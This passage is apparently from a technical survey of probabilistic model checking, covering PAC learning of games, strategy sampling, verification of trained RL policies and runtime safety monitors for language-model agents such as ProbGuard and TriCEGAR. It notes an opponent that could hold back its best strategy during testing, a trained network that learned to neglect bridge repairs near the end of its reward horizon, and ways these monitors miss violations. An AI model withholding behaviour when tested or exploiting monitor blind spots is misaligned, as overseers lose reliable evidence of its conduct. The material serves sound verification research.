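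These figures apply the whole allowed error to one bound, but all the bounds have to hold at the same time. The program therefore divides the allowed error by the largest possible number of transitions. If the model has six actions and no transition probability is below 0.5, each action has at most two successors, so each bound gets a twelfth of the error. This raises c after the five tries from 0.48 to 0.69. The increase is modest because δ appears only inside a logarithm. The program also has to divide the error among the rounds, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on.

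An earlier PAC method for MDPs would need over a billion steps on this example before it first improved a bound, and about 10³³⁸ steps for a consensus protocol with 272 states. *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP* (Agarwal, Guha and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with long-run average rewards. A simple method would learn every transition probability to the same precision, then use a general theorem to bound the error in the result. This takes astronomically many samples even for a handful of states, because the theorem doesn't account for how much each transition affects the result. The paper's algorithm, like the 2019 one, computes directly with the interval estimated for each probability, so intervals can stay wide where they hardly affect the result.

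### Deciding that a run is going in circles

Without a time limit, the program has to decide when to give up on a run that keeps revisiting the same group of states. If an action in the group had a way out, that transition would have at least the smallest transition probability in the model, p_min. The chance that n tries of the action all miss it is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this below δ, we need

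n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

With p_min = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, this gives 5.7, so six tries are enough. Each action that seems to keep the run inside the group needs six tries, which can come from different runs. The program then ends the run and lowers the upper values in the group, as interval iteration does for games. If the group has no way out and doesn't contain the goal, its upper values become 0.

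Larger models need more tries. Suppose a model has 10,000 actions over all its states, p_min is 0.05 and the total allowed error is 0.1. The allowed error for each bound is then 0.0000005, and each action needs 283 tries. If p_min is 0.001, each action needs 18,412 tries.

### What the program must know

The program doesn't need the model, but it does need the following:

- which state the system is in at every moment;
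- whose turn it is in that state, and which actions are available;
- a number above 0 that no transition probability falls below, to use as p_min;
- in an easier version of the problem, how many successors each action has.

Computer scientists call the problem "grey box" if the program knows the successors and "black box" if it doesn't.

No method can give a PAC guarantee for questions without a time limit unless we know either p_min or the successors. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a coin that we toss until it lands heads. The probability that heads ever comes up is 1 if the coin has any chance of landing heads and 0 otherwise, and we cannot tell which from any finite number of tails.

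The guarantee can also fail if p_min is too high. Suppose we set it to 1/3, but one way out of a group has probability 0.01. Six tries will all miss it with probability 0.94. If they do, the program concludes that a robot in the group is stuck there forever, when it is certain to get out eventually.

Which of the two is easier to know depends on the system. Ashok and colleagues point out that chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and that we can read p_min from the text of a PRISM model without building its state space. For systems that occasionally malfunction, engineers may know which errors can occur but not a lower bound on how often the rarest one occurs.

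The problem is much easier if the program is given each action's possible successors. Once all of them have been observed, it needs no more tries to rule out a hidden way out, and any unassigned probability must belong to these successors. Suppose a robot must take ten actions in a row to reach its goal, each with only one possible result, and the program has tried each action 1,000 times. With an error probability of 0.0000005 per bound, the lower bound on each action's chance of working is only 0.915, because an unseen successor might exist. For all ten actions, the lower bound falls to 0.41. If the program is told that each action has one successor, the bound is 1.

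*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) handles the missing time limit differently, by stopping after 2(L + 1)/ε steps, where L reflects how long successful runs take on average. Runs that would reach the goal after that add at most ε/2 to the probability of reaching it. With L = 9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 200 steps.

### An opponent that holds back during testing

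Learning also requires samples of the opponent's actions. Ashok and colleagues therefore assume that either the tester can choose the opponent's actions or the opponent plays fairly, meaning it keeps trying all its actions. Otherwise, they warn, the opponent could avoid its best strategy during the test.

The result then depends on which of the opponent's actions are listed in the program's input. Suppose robot B can block robot A's way but lets it pass in all 10,000 test runs. If the input lists "block" as one of B's actions but there is no data on it, the lower bound for that action stays at 0. The interval for A's chance of getting through is then 0 to nearly 1, which is correct but useless. If the input omits "block", the program may compute an interval from 0.988 to 1 at a 95% confidence level, although the true probability that A can guarantee is 0. The same happens if the analyst treats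 B's behaviour during the test as part of a random environment.

A fair opponent can still make learning slow. If it plays its best action on only one visit in 1,000, the program needs about 283,000 visits to record that action 283 times.

The condition is easy to meet when one team owns all the robots or can choose every action in a simulator, but hard to meet with a competitor's robots. An opponent that knows about the test also has a reason to withhold some actions. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) extends PAC learning to players who move at the same time, but it still has this difficulty. Its algorithm first computes how reliably a run can reach every combination of a state and a joint action. It does this with a robust MDP, in which a single decision-maker picks everyone's actions, so in effect the players have to cooperate while the program gathers data.

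### Thirty minutes on 16 benchmarks

Ashok and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 benchmarks, 11 of them with fewer than 10,000 states. Each run had 30 minutes, one processor core and one gigabyte of memory. The table shows the intervals for six of the benchmarks.

| Model | States | True value | Successor counts known | Successor counts unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.108 | 0.104 to 0.113 | 0.069 to 0.240 |
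| Pacman | 498 | 0.5511 | 0.5508 to 0.5514 | 0.548 to 0.556 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0.133 to 1 |
| Cloud deployment (game) | 8,842 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 to 1 | 0.951 to 1 |
| Team formation (game) | 12,476 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Energy sharing (game) | 62,245 | 0.989 | 0.903 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |

With known successor counts, the interval was less than 0.01 wide on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. When the counts were unknown, it was less than 0.1 wide on only six, and on five it didn't shrink at all. Two of these five were queries about a 62,245-state version of the energy-sharing scheme, where the program didn't finish its first 10,000 simulations. Using fewer simulations per round let it go on to value iteration, but the interval still didn't shrink.

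The results with known successor counts are less impressive than they look. The program found the exact answer on eight benchmarks, and in all eight the answer is 1. As with Herman's ring, whether a probability is 1 depends only on which transitions exist, so these benchmarks barely test how well the program learns probabilities. Only five benchmarks have a true value between 0.1 and 0.99, and on those the interval widths ranged from 0.0006 to 0.096.

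Estimates can be imprecise for models with few states too. On a 41-state Markov chain that was not among the 16 benchmarks, the interval ran from 0.11 to 0.99 even with known successor counts.

The published intervals may also be too narrow. According to *Confidence Sequences*, the algorithm is sound, but the original program had a bug and did not divide the allowed error properly. Even so, every interval that Ashok and colleagues reported contains the true value.

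The PAC guarantee has two parts. First, whenever the user stops the program, its current interval is correct with the stated probability, although it may be as wide as 0 to 1. Second, Ashok and colleagues prove that the interval can become as narrow as desired, but only for a version that uses slightly wider bounds and an extremely large number of simulations. They don't know whether the version they tested always converges.

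### State explosion as a shortage of data

For a fixed strategy, simulation needs no more runs for twenty agents than for two. A program that learns transition probabilities loses this advantage because it needs separate samples for each joint action in each joint state. Two robots on the 24 × 24 grid have 330,626 joint states with up to nine joint actions each. Trying every joint action 100 times in each state would take about 300 million steps, and adding a third robot would raise that to about 500 billion.

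Some joint states are also hard to reach. Each simulation has to start in the initial state, so if only one run in 1,000 passes through a certain state, collecting 100 samples from it takes about 100,000 runs.

Memory use also grows, because the program keeps a counter for every transition it has encountered. Guided simulation helps when only part of the model matters. With known successor counts, the program explored 7% of the 27,766 states of a resource-sharing protocol before it found the exact answer. On the energy-sharing game, it explored about 70% of the states. When the probabilities were known, PRISM-games had checked a version of that game with 178,272 states in about 17 seconds.

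### Getting more from each sample

Later researchers have greatly reduced the number of samples needed. Meggendorfer and colleagues first replaced the Hoeffding bounds with better intervals for single probabilities, such as Clopper-Pearson. This change cut the number of samples by a factor of about 1.3 on average.

Skipping the probabilities that don't affect the answer saved much more. If a robot can move at will between the rooms of a building, it can eventually get from any room to any other with probability 1, however often its wheels slip. The program then needs to estimate only the probabilities of transitions that lead out of the building. Similarly, if one state can be entered only from one other state by one action, the program can estimate the probability of both steps together.

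The team measured how many samples the improved method needed to match the precision of the old one. On nine queries it needed 2 to 134 times fewer, and on six of them more than 10 times fewer. For a protocol that assigns network addresses, it needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. In some cases, however, the old method's precision was poor. On one query about a wireless network, the old method used 2.5 million samples and reached a precision of 0.91, where 1 means no information. The improved method needed 179,000 samples to reach the same precision.

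*Confidence Sequences* found a flaw in most of the methods that followed the 2019 algorithm. These methods alternate between sampling and computing until the result is precise enough, but they use the full permitted error probability in every round. This is the early-stopping problem again, and it invalidates their proofs. The paper found no case where the existing programs fail reliably, probably because the Hoeffding bounds are so conservative. Ashok and colleagues had avoided the flaw by dividing the error probability among the rounds.

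The 2026 method gives each action its own confidence sequence, so value iteration can use each new sample immediately. Value iteration needs only the average value of an action's successors, so the best variant works out directly which averages the data rule out, without estimating individual probabilities.

The paper reports that its new program needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the 2019 method, counting whichever method did best on each model. The best single method needed 1.3 times as many samples as that, so its advantage over the 2019 method is a factor of about 38. The tests used moderately sized models with known successors, and the program still has to store the states it visits.

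### Trying strategies at random

If a simulator is available, a program can avoid storing states by sampling strategies instead of learning the model. Lightweight strategy sampling represents each strategy as a number, for example one with 32 bits. When a run reaches a state with k possible actions, the program feeds this number and a description of the state into a hash function, which outputs a new number. The remainder after dividing the new number by k determines which action to take. The same strategy number always gives the same choice in the same state, so the program can follow a consistent strategy without storing a table of choices, and its memory use stays constant however many states the model has.

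The program draws many strategy numbers at random and estimates each strategy's success probability by ordinary simulation. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes smart sampling, which runs each strategy a few times, drops the worst ones and runs the rest more times. The final estimate needs fresh runs because the best strategy in the earlier runs may have done well by chance. If 1,000 strategies each succeed half the time and get ten runs each, at least one of them succeeds in all ten with probability 0.62.

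Sampling strategies gives only a lower bound on the highest achievable probability. If a sampled strategy succeeds with probability 0.7, the maximum is at least 0.7, but an unsampled strategy might do better. Proving safety requires an upper bound on the probability of a crash. If a sampled strategy causes a crash with probability 0.3, the system is dangerous, but finding only harmless strategies in a sample, however large, does not prove that it is safe. In the example with twenty choices, one strategy in a million always causes a crash, and a sample of 10,000 strategies has a 0.99 probability of including no such strategy.

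The share of good strategies matters more than the total number. A household in the energy-sharing game has 2⁴²⁶⁴ strategies, but if only ten of its choices matter, about one strategy in 1,000 gets all ten right. We usually don't know this share, and D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) remark in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that finding it would essentially solve the original problem.

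In a game between players A and B, sampling both players' strategies gives no bound on the chance of success that A can guarantee. The sample may omit A's best strategy, which makes the estimate too low, and it may also omit B's best reply, which makes it too high. We can't tell which error is larger.

In November 2025, D'Argenio and colleagues extended strategy sampling to problems with several objectives. A satellite operator, for example, may want to collect as much data as possible without draining the battery. The best trade-offs form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. The program simulates each sampled strategy and computes a confidence interval for every objective. It reports the pessimistic end of each interval, so the reported trade-offs are achievable with the stated confidence, though the true front may be better. If the program ran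 forever and could represent every strategy, it would eventually enclose the front from both sides. However, its 32-bit representation allows only about four billion strategies, and each experiment sampled fewer than 10,000.

On a tree-shaped model with two objectives and an estimated 2.7 billion states, the method took between 3 and 11 seconds, while the exhaustive tools timed out after an hour. The quality of the method's result is unknown because there was no exact Pareto front to compare it with.

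On models with a known front, the quality of the results varied widely. D'Argenio and colleagues measured quality as the factor by which the worst result would have to improve to match the true front. The factor was between 1.01 and 1.08, depending on the settings, for a smaller version of the tree (2,560 states), and between 44 and 117 for a model of a robot carrying breakable bottles (40.6 million states). It was infinite for several grid models in which a robot should avoid puddles. This happens when the best possible cost is 0 and every sampled strategy has some cost.

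## Agents trained by reinforcement learning: checking fixed policies

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The result is usually a neural network that takes a description of the current state and outputs an action. After training, there is no need to search for the network's strategy, because running the network shows which action it picks. If every agent is such a network, a stochastic game becomes a Markov chain.

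Agents with a high average reward can still be unsafe, because the average can hide rare crashes and doesn't measure whether events happen in a required order. We can check both by model checking the Markov chain.

### Building only the part the networks can reach

Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, applies this idea to games in which several trained networks take turns. A PRISM model describes the environment, and one of its variables records whose turn it is. A tool called COOL-MC then builds the chain as follows:

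1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the state to the network whose turn it is, and read off its action.
3. Add the states to which this action can lead, with their probabilities, and ignore all other actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until there are none left.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability that a PCTL formula holds.

COOL-MC evaluates networks only in states that can occur and doesn't need to analyse their internals. Most tools for verifying trained policies do analyse them, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). Those tools check whether a network picks an unsafe action for any input in a given region, which is an NP-hard problem. They ignore what happens after that action, whereas COOL-MC's result covers whole runs.

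Suppose two networks take turns moving a cart along a track. On each turn, the acting network can push the cart left, leave it in place or push it right. In a second version, the track is slippery, so each action can have any of the three outcomes. The table covers ten turns, and a state consists of the cart's position and the number of turns taken.

| | All actions allowed | Networks fixed |
|---|---|---|
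| Firm track: possible sequences | 59,049 | 1 |
| Firm track: states | 121 | 11 |
| Firm track: transitions | 300 | 10 |
| Slippery track: possible sequences | 3.5 billion | 59,049 |
| Slippery track: states | 121 | 121 |
| Slippery track: transitions | 900 | 300 |

Fixing the networks removes two of the three actions in every turn, so it divides the number of sequences by 3¹⁰ on either track. But a model checker stores states, and many sequences lead to the same state. On the slippery track, the cart can still reach by chance every position it could reach before the networks were fixed, so fixing them reduces the number of transitions but not the number of states.

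A larger model shows the same effect. In *COOL-MC* (2026), Gross checks a network that chooses repairs for three bridges that deteriorate at random. With a full budget, the network has 63 affordable combinations of repairs to choose from. Restricting the model to the network's choices cut the number of transitions by a factor of 224, from 50.9 million to 227,468, but cut the number of states by a factor of less than six, from 156,579 to 27,856.

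The saving can also disappear if the network itself randomises. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* compares the two kinds of network on three small games. The 2024 paper gives these model sizes and total times:

| Game | Deterministic network | Randomising network | All actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 123 states, 2.5 s | 496 states, 11 s | 496 states, 0.06 s |
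| Avoidance | 625 states, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 2 s |
| Crazy Climber | 8,192 states, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 0.4 s |

When the full model fits into memory, checking it can be hundreds of times faster than checking the trained policy, because the program doesn't have to run a network in every state. However, this gives the probability for the worst possible policy, not the trained one. In the Avoidance game, the trained network collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84, while the worst possible policy is certain to collide.

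Gross's method for turn-based games handles a randomising network by always taking its most likely action. This keeps the chain small but can change the result. In Crazy Climber, the deterministic network never collides, while the randomising one is certain to collide because even a rare mistake will happen if the game goes on long enough.

### A hundred agents and a hundred states

Gross tested the turn-based method on four games, using a laptop processor and 16 gigabytes of memory:

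| Game | Agents | Event | Probability | States | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, 5 health points each, no potions | 2 | agent 1 wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 |
| Pokémon, 20 health points, one potion | 2 | agent 1 uses its potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2 | agent 2 marks three cells in a given order | 1 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Coin collecting on a 4 × 4 grid | 3 | agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 |
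| Bandit game | 25 | agent 1 loses | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Bandit game | 100 | agent 1 loses | 0 | 100 | 296 |

For the Pokémon battle with 20 health points, checking the full joint model ran out of memory at 31.5 million states, whereas the chain for the two trained networks had at most a few thousand. For a complete battle, with 100 health points and more items, the full model also ran out of memory, and COOL-MC hadn't finished after 24 hours. At its speed on the smaller battle, COOL-MC would process about 1.4 million states in 24 hours, so the chain for a complete battle is probably larger than that.

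In the bandit game, each agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, one riskier than the other. The largest full model that could be checked had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states, or 24 × 2²², which suggests that each extra agent roughly doubles the number of states. If that pattern holds, the full model for a hundred agents would have more than 10³¹ joint states. With the agents' networks fixed, the model for a hundred agents had only 100.

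That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the chain for a hundred agents has 100 states and 100 transitions, so every state has exactly one successor and nothing random happens. A single simulation of 100 steps would visit every state. The benchmark shows that fixed networks can make an enormous game trivial, but not that the method can handle a hundred agents whose actions have uncertain results. The coin-collecting game, which has three agents, is a better test of interaction.

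Running the networks takes most of the time. The average time per state rose from 0.1 seconds with 25 agents to about 3 seconds with 100. Gross identifies this as the main limit on the number of agents.

### What the probability covers

The result holds only for the networks and environment model that were checked. Suppose two trained robots never crash at the doorway because one always tries to pass and the other always waits. If someone retrains the second robot and it now also always tries to pass, a crash becomes certain. The first check doesn't reveal this because the chain it built has no crash state.

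The same applies if a human or another company's robot takes the second robot's place. To cover every possible partner, we can fix only our own network, leave the partner's choices open and compute the worst case. This brings back many of the branches: on the firm track, where each player moves five times, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences with one network fixed, compared with one when both are fixed.

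Checking the full model is still useful when feasible, because it shows how good a policy could be. Under the bridge network's policy, the probability that a bridge fails within 20 years is 3.5%, compared with 0 under the best policy. Gross made up many of the deterioration rates, so these figures describe an invented example.

COOL-MC can also feed a network altered inputs and recompute the probabilities. When Gross changed the bridge network's input so that every year appeared to be one of the last four, the failure probability rose from 3.5% to 7.5%. The network had apparently learned to neglect repairs near the end of the 20 years, because a collapse after that does not reduce its reward. An operator who kept using the network beyond that period would be left with bridges in worse condition than the 3.5% suggests.

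### Simulating a trained driver

On the slippery track, fixing the networks didn't reduce the number of states, but a simulated run still has only ten steps. Deep statistical model checking uses such runs, simulating the environment and using the network to make each choice. Klauck (2022) describes the method, which she developed with four colleagues, in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* and tests it on a driving game called Racetrack.

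A car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, a neural network chooses one of nine accelerations, which has no effect with probability 0.2 because the road is slippery. The network receives 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. In training, it earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost between 20 and 50 for a crash. With larger penalties, networks learned to stand still or drive in circles.

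Klauck estimated the probability of a crash separately for every starting cell, with an error of at most 0.01 at a 95% confidence level, and coloured the cells accordingly. On two of the three maps, the probability was mostly below 0.1. On the third, a ring-shaped track, it was above 0.25 in large areas.

The 95% confidence level applies to each map cell separately, so up to one cell in twenty may be off by more than 0.01. The colours also distinguish probabilities below 0.002 from those below 0.01, which is finer than the permitted error. A low crash probability doesn't mean that the car reaches the goal, since from many cells in the first half of the largest map it often neither crashed nor arrived.

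The maps revealed faults that did not appear in the training scores. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training on the largest map, the average score rose slightly, but the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On the ring, a network trained only from the starting line happened to find the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper half. Training from random positions fixed this.

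Klauck then raised the chance that an acceleration has no effect from 0.2 to 0.5 without retraining the network. Some loss was unavoidable on the more slippery road, so she used exhaustive checking to compute the best achievable probability of reaching the goal. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. In one small area near the start, the network did slightly better than it had at 0.2, because the extra slipping carried the car out of a region where the network had learned to stop or circle.

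To test how the method scales, Klauck divided each cell of the largest map into up to 25 smaller ones, which raised the number of states to almost 150 million. The time per starting cell grew only linearly with the scaling factor, and it grew mainly because the runs got longer. The number of runs hardly changed and depended more on the quality of the driver, because networks that nearly always crash or nearly always succeed need fewer runs than mediocre ones. Covering whole maps still took a lot of computation, since a finer map has more starting cells. The scaling study took 114,129 hours of processing time, or about 13 years, spread over many processors.

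The method treats the network as a black box but, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out, it needs an executable formal model of the task. Racetrack also has only one car. If the model leaves other agents' choices open, Klauck's tool picks their actions at random, as PRISM does, so it would not simulate a second car driving with a purpose. She notes that the method could in principle use a separate network for each agent.

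### Agents that act at the same moment

When agents act simultaneously, a program can build the chain the same way, by running all the networks in every state. But drones and robots often choose actions based on messages and memories, which then have to be part of the state. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) therefore simplifies both the networks and the team.

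Farooq and Iqbal study drones that search for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid and send each other one of 128 possible messages. They replace each policy network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. With five drones, the trees pick the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. They then use PRISM to check the drones in pairs, representing the rest of the team by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. The sum of the collision probabilities for all pairs is an upper limit on the team's collision probability, provided that the probability for each pair is right.

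| Drones | Pairs | States | Total time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 142,000 | 18 minutes | 0.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 | 1.28 million | 52 minutes | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 21 | 9.87 million | 3 hours 46 minutes | 12.4 GB |

It isn't clear what these state counts include. Farooq and Iqbal put each two-drone model at about 160,000 states, which is more than the figure for three drones. 21 such models would have only 3.4 million states in total.

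For five drones, the collision probability was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. Farooq and Iqbal state that this result applies to the simplified model, not the networks. A tree that disagrees with its network on 2.1% of decisions could behave very differently over 200 steps. The worst-case bound on the added collision probability is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

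They also simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%. If that means 20 collisions, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has an upper limit of 0.31%. This simulation, which they ran to validate the trees, is stronger evidence than the model check that the networks' collision rate is below 1%, because it uses neither the trees nor the simplified teammates. It also showed that the trees were less accurate for other requirements. The probability of capturing all three targets was 43.8% for the trees and 48.2% for the networks.

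Adding up the collision probabilities of pairs also works less well for larger teams. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so 0.03% per pair would add up to 1.35%, which is over the limit even if the team's actual collision probability is under it.

Another way to avoid the joint model is to check each agent alone. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for cooperating agents with memory, and a team passes if every agent meets its own requirement. This takes little computation, but it misses failures that no single agent causes. At the doorway, either robot can reasonably try to pass, and they crash only if both try. A rule for individual robots could prevent the crash only by forbidding at least one of them to try. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to ensure a team is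 safe, and that the field has no standard benchmarks for checking policies over many steps.

Testing only aims to find failures. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gross, Betten and Spieker look for starting positions from which a team is likely to fail. Their agents share one reward, and each agent's network estimates how much reward is still to come. If one network estimates 100 and another estimates 20 from the same position, at least one of them is wrong, so the program runs a test from there. It skips positions where the estimates roughly agree. This method found more failures than random or evolutionary search in most of the configurations they tried.

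The program compares the estimates only at the start of an episode, so it can miss disagreements that arise later. Because it picks suspicious positions, the share of tests that fail doesn't estimate how often the team fails in normal use.

### Policies that see images

The networks in Racetrack and the Pokémon battles receive exact numbers such as positions and health points. A camera image contains far more data. There are about 10²²¹⁹⁴ possible images of 96 × 96 pixels with 256 shades of grey, so no program can include them all in its states.

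One solution is to keep the physical state and compute the image from it. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a second network that generates the camera image for any state, for example a 96 × 96 greyscale picture. A verification program can then follow the system from state to image to action. The result applies to the real system only if the generated images resemble what the camera would record. The images are also simple so far. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), which also relies on an image generator, requires greyscale images of fairly low resolution.

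We can also leave out the images and model only the mistakes they cause. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) does this for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car chooses between pushing left, pushing right and doing nothing. One network estimates the car's position from a picture, and another chooses the action from this estimate and the car's true velocity. The model gives a range for the probability of each possible estimate, like the ranges for the die in the Orchard game, and a model checker computes the worst case over these ranges. Fog or different lighting could push the true error rates outside the ranges, so the method also statistically compares the ranges with the vision network's behaviour in a new environment.

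## Language-model agents: learned Markov chains and simulated societies

The networks in Racetrack and the Pokémon battles computed each action from a handful of numbers. Many newer agents run on a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and act by writing commands, for example to run a program or send a file. Each command can depend on the agent's instructions, its notes and the results of all its earlier actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens, so a model checker can't build the agent's Markov chain state by state.

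To get around this, researchers have either summarised the agent's logged behaviour in a small model and checked that model, or kept the language model in a simulation and estimated probabilities from the runs. The small model is useful only if it keeps the information that affects the outcome. The simulation keeps all the information, but a single run can take minutes.

### Learning a small chain from logs

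*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) reduces each moment in an agent's log to a few yes-or-no facts. In the paper's example, a household robot must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is a state. The program counts the moves between states and turns the counts into probabilities. Of 184 logged moves out of the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", 31 turn the stove on, so this move gets a probability of 0.168.

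Some moves are possible but never occur in the logs. In the household tests, the program therefore adds 1 to the count of every move that an expert has declared possible. Suppose the logs contain 30 moves out of a state with three possible successors, one of which never occurs. The program gives that successor a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. A run that passes through the state 20 times then has a 46% chance of moving to that successor at least once. With few logs, these added counts can account for much of a predicted risk.

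While the agent works, PRISM computes the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions. With θ = 0.9, for example, a predicted probability of 0.86 triggers an intervention.

The method has a PAC guarantee if there are enough logs. The number of logs required grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly errors in single transitions affect the final probability. For an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence, the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs. In the driving tests, the car stays in the same state in more than 99.9% of steps, which makes the factor at least ten million. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore use a weaker guarantee for driving, which covers only the requirement being checked and needs 185 to 1,016 runs. Okamoto's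 bound gives the lower figure, 185, for simply counting the runs that end badly.

They learned each model from 30 runs, so none of their test results has the PAC guarantee. By Okamoto's bound, counting outcomes in 30 runs would leave an error of 0.25.

### How good the predictions were

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios, but how early it did so depended on the threshold, as did the number of false alarms in safe runs:

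| Threshold θ | Shortest warning | Longest warning | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe run, so alarms at that setting don't distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings gave less than a second's notice. Each check took about 100 milliseconds, as long as one of the car's control cycles, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest checking once every ten cycles.

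The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so each run was apparently either unsafe or completed, but not both. The last column gives the remaining share.

| Response to a warning | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
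| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

At the strictest setting, ProbGuard cut unsafe runs by 94%, but only by stopping 87% of all runs. Stopping the same share at random would have left 5.3% of all runs unsafe and 7.7% completed. The predictions were therefore better than chance, but most of the reduction came from stopping so many runs. Warning the agent instead was a better compromise, because the agent could change its plan and still finish.

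Computing a probability took 430 milliseconds on average. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, ProbGuard can compute the probability for every state in advance and look it up when needed. This brought the delay below 50 milliseconds for 32 states, which is short compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

### Learning an MDP while the agent runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the model while the agent runs. The program records each tool the agent uses and what happens next, learns an MDP from these records and repeatedly passes it to Storm. Koohestani demonstrates it on an agent that repairs software bugs with 14 tools. The developer defines the MDP's states by hand, for example "collecting information" or "trying to fix the bug". Koohestani reports no error rates or measurements of computational overhead, and notes that rechecking the whole model could require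 a lot of computation for complex agents.

An MDP leaves the choice of tool open, so its probabilities don't describe what the agent usually does. In the demonstration, after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. Suppose the repair fails with probability 0.6 after a code search and 0.05 after the other tool. The MDP then gives a minimum failure probability of 0.05 and a maximum of 0.6, while the agent's usual choices give about 0.46.

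*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research, reports the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure. The paper describes these as conservative indicators of risk, but both assume the best possible choice of tools. An alarm triggered at a minimum failure probability of 0.3 would never go off for the agent in this example, although the agent fails almost half the time.

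TriCEGAR also removes the need to define states by hand. It builds a decision tree from the logs, choosing the yes-or-no questions whose answers best predict which tool the agent will use next. Each leaf of the tree becomes a state. In a test with 1,000 normal runs of a file-handling agent and 1,000 runs with planted anomalies, it detected unusually long or short runs and unusual ratios of reading to writing. It also raised many false alarms about the ratios, which Koohestani and colleagues attribute to states that cover too many different situations. They plan to add a step that splits such states but haven't built it.

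### Why more logs do not repair a bad state

Suppose an agent edits a document, sends it for review, edits it again and publishes it. The true Markov chain has four states (first edit, review, second edit, published), and every move has probability 1. If both edits have the label "editing" in the log, the learned chain has three states. Half the logged moves out of "editing" lead to review and half lead to publication, so each move gets probability 1/2.

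In the learned chain, the agent has a 1/2 probability of publishing without any review, when the true probability is 0. Even a million logs would only bring the estimate closer to 1/2, because that is the correct frequency for the merged state. The error can also hide a violation. If a rule requires two reviews, the agent breaks it in every run, but the learned chain gives a probability of 1/4 that it complies.

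Both errors arise because the next move depends on how the agent reached the current state, which a Markov chain assumes it doesn't. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state that their PAC bounds do not cover an inadequate choice of states. The mistake here would be easy to catch by counting the moves out of "editing" separately for runs that have just started and runs that have just come from a review. Dependence on events further back is harder to find, because there are far more possible histories to compare and fewer logs of each.

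TriCEGAR's tree would separate the two edits if the logs included the number of reviews, since the agent's next action differs. But it can miss differences that affect only the result. Suppose an agent deletes a folder in the same way whether or not a backup exists. The backup doesn't help predict the agent's action, so the tree doesn't split on it. If half the folders have backups, the merged state gives a probability of 1/2 for losing data, when the true probability is 0 with a backup and 1 without.

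### Checking the text itself

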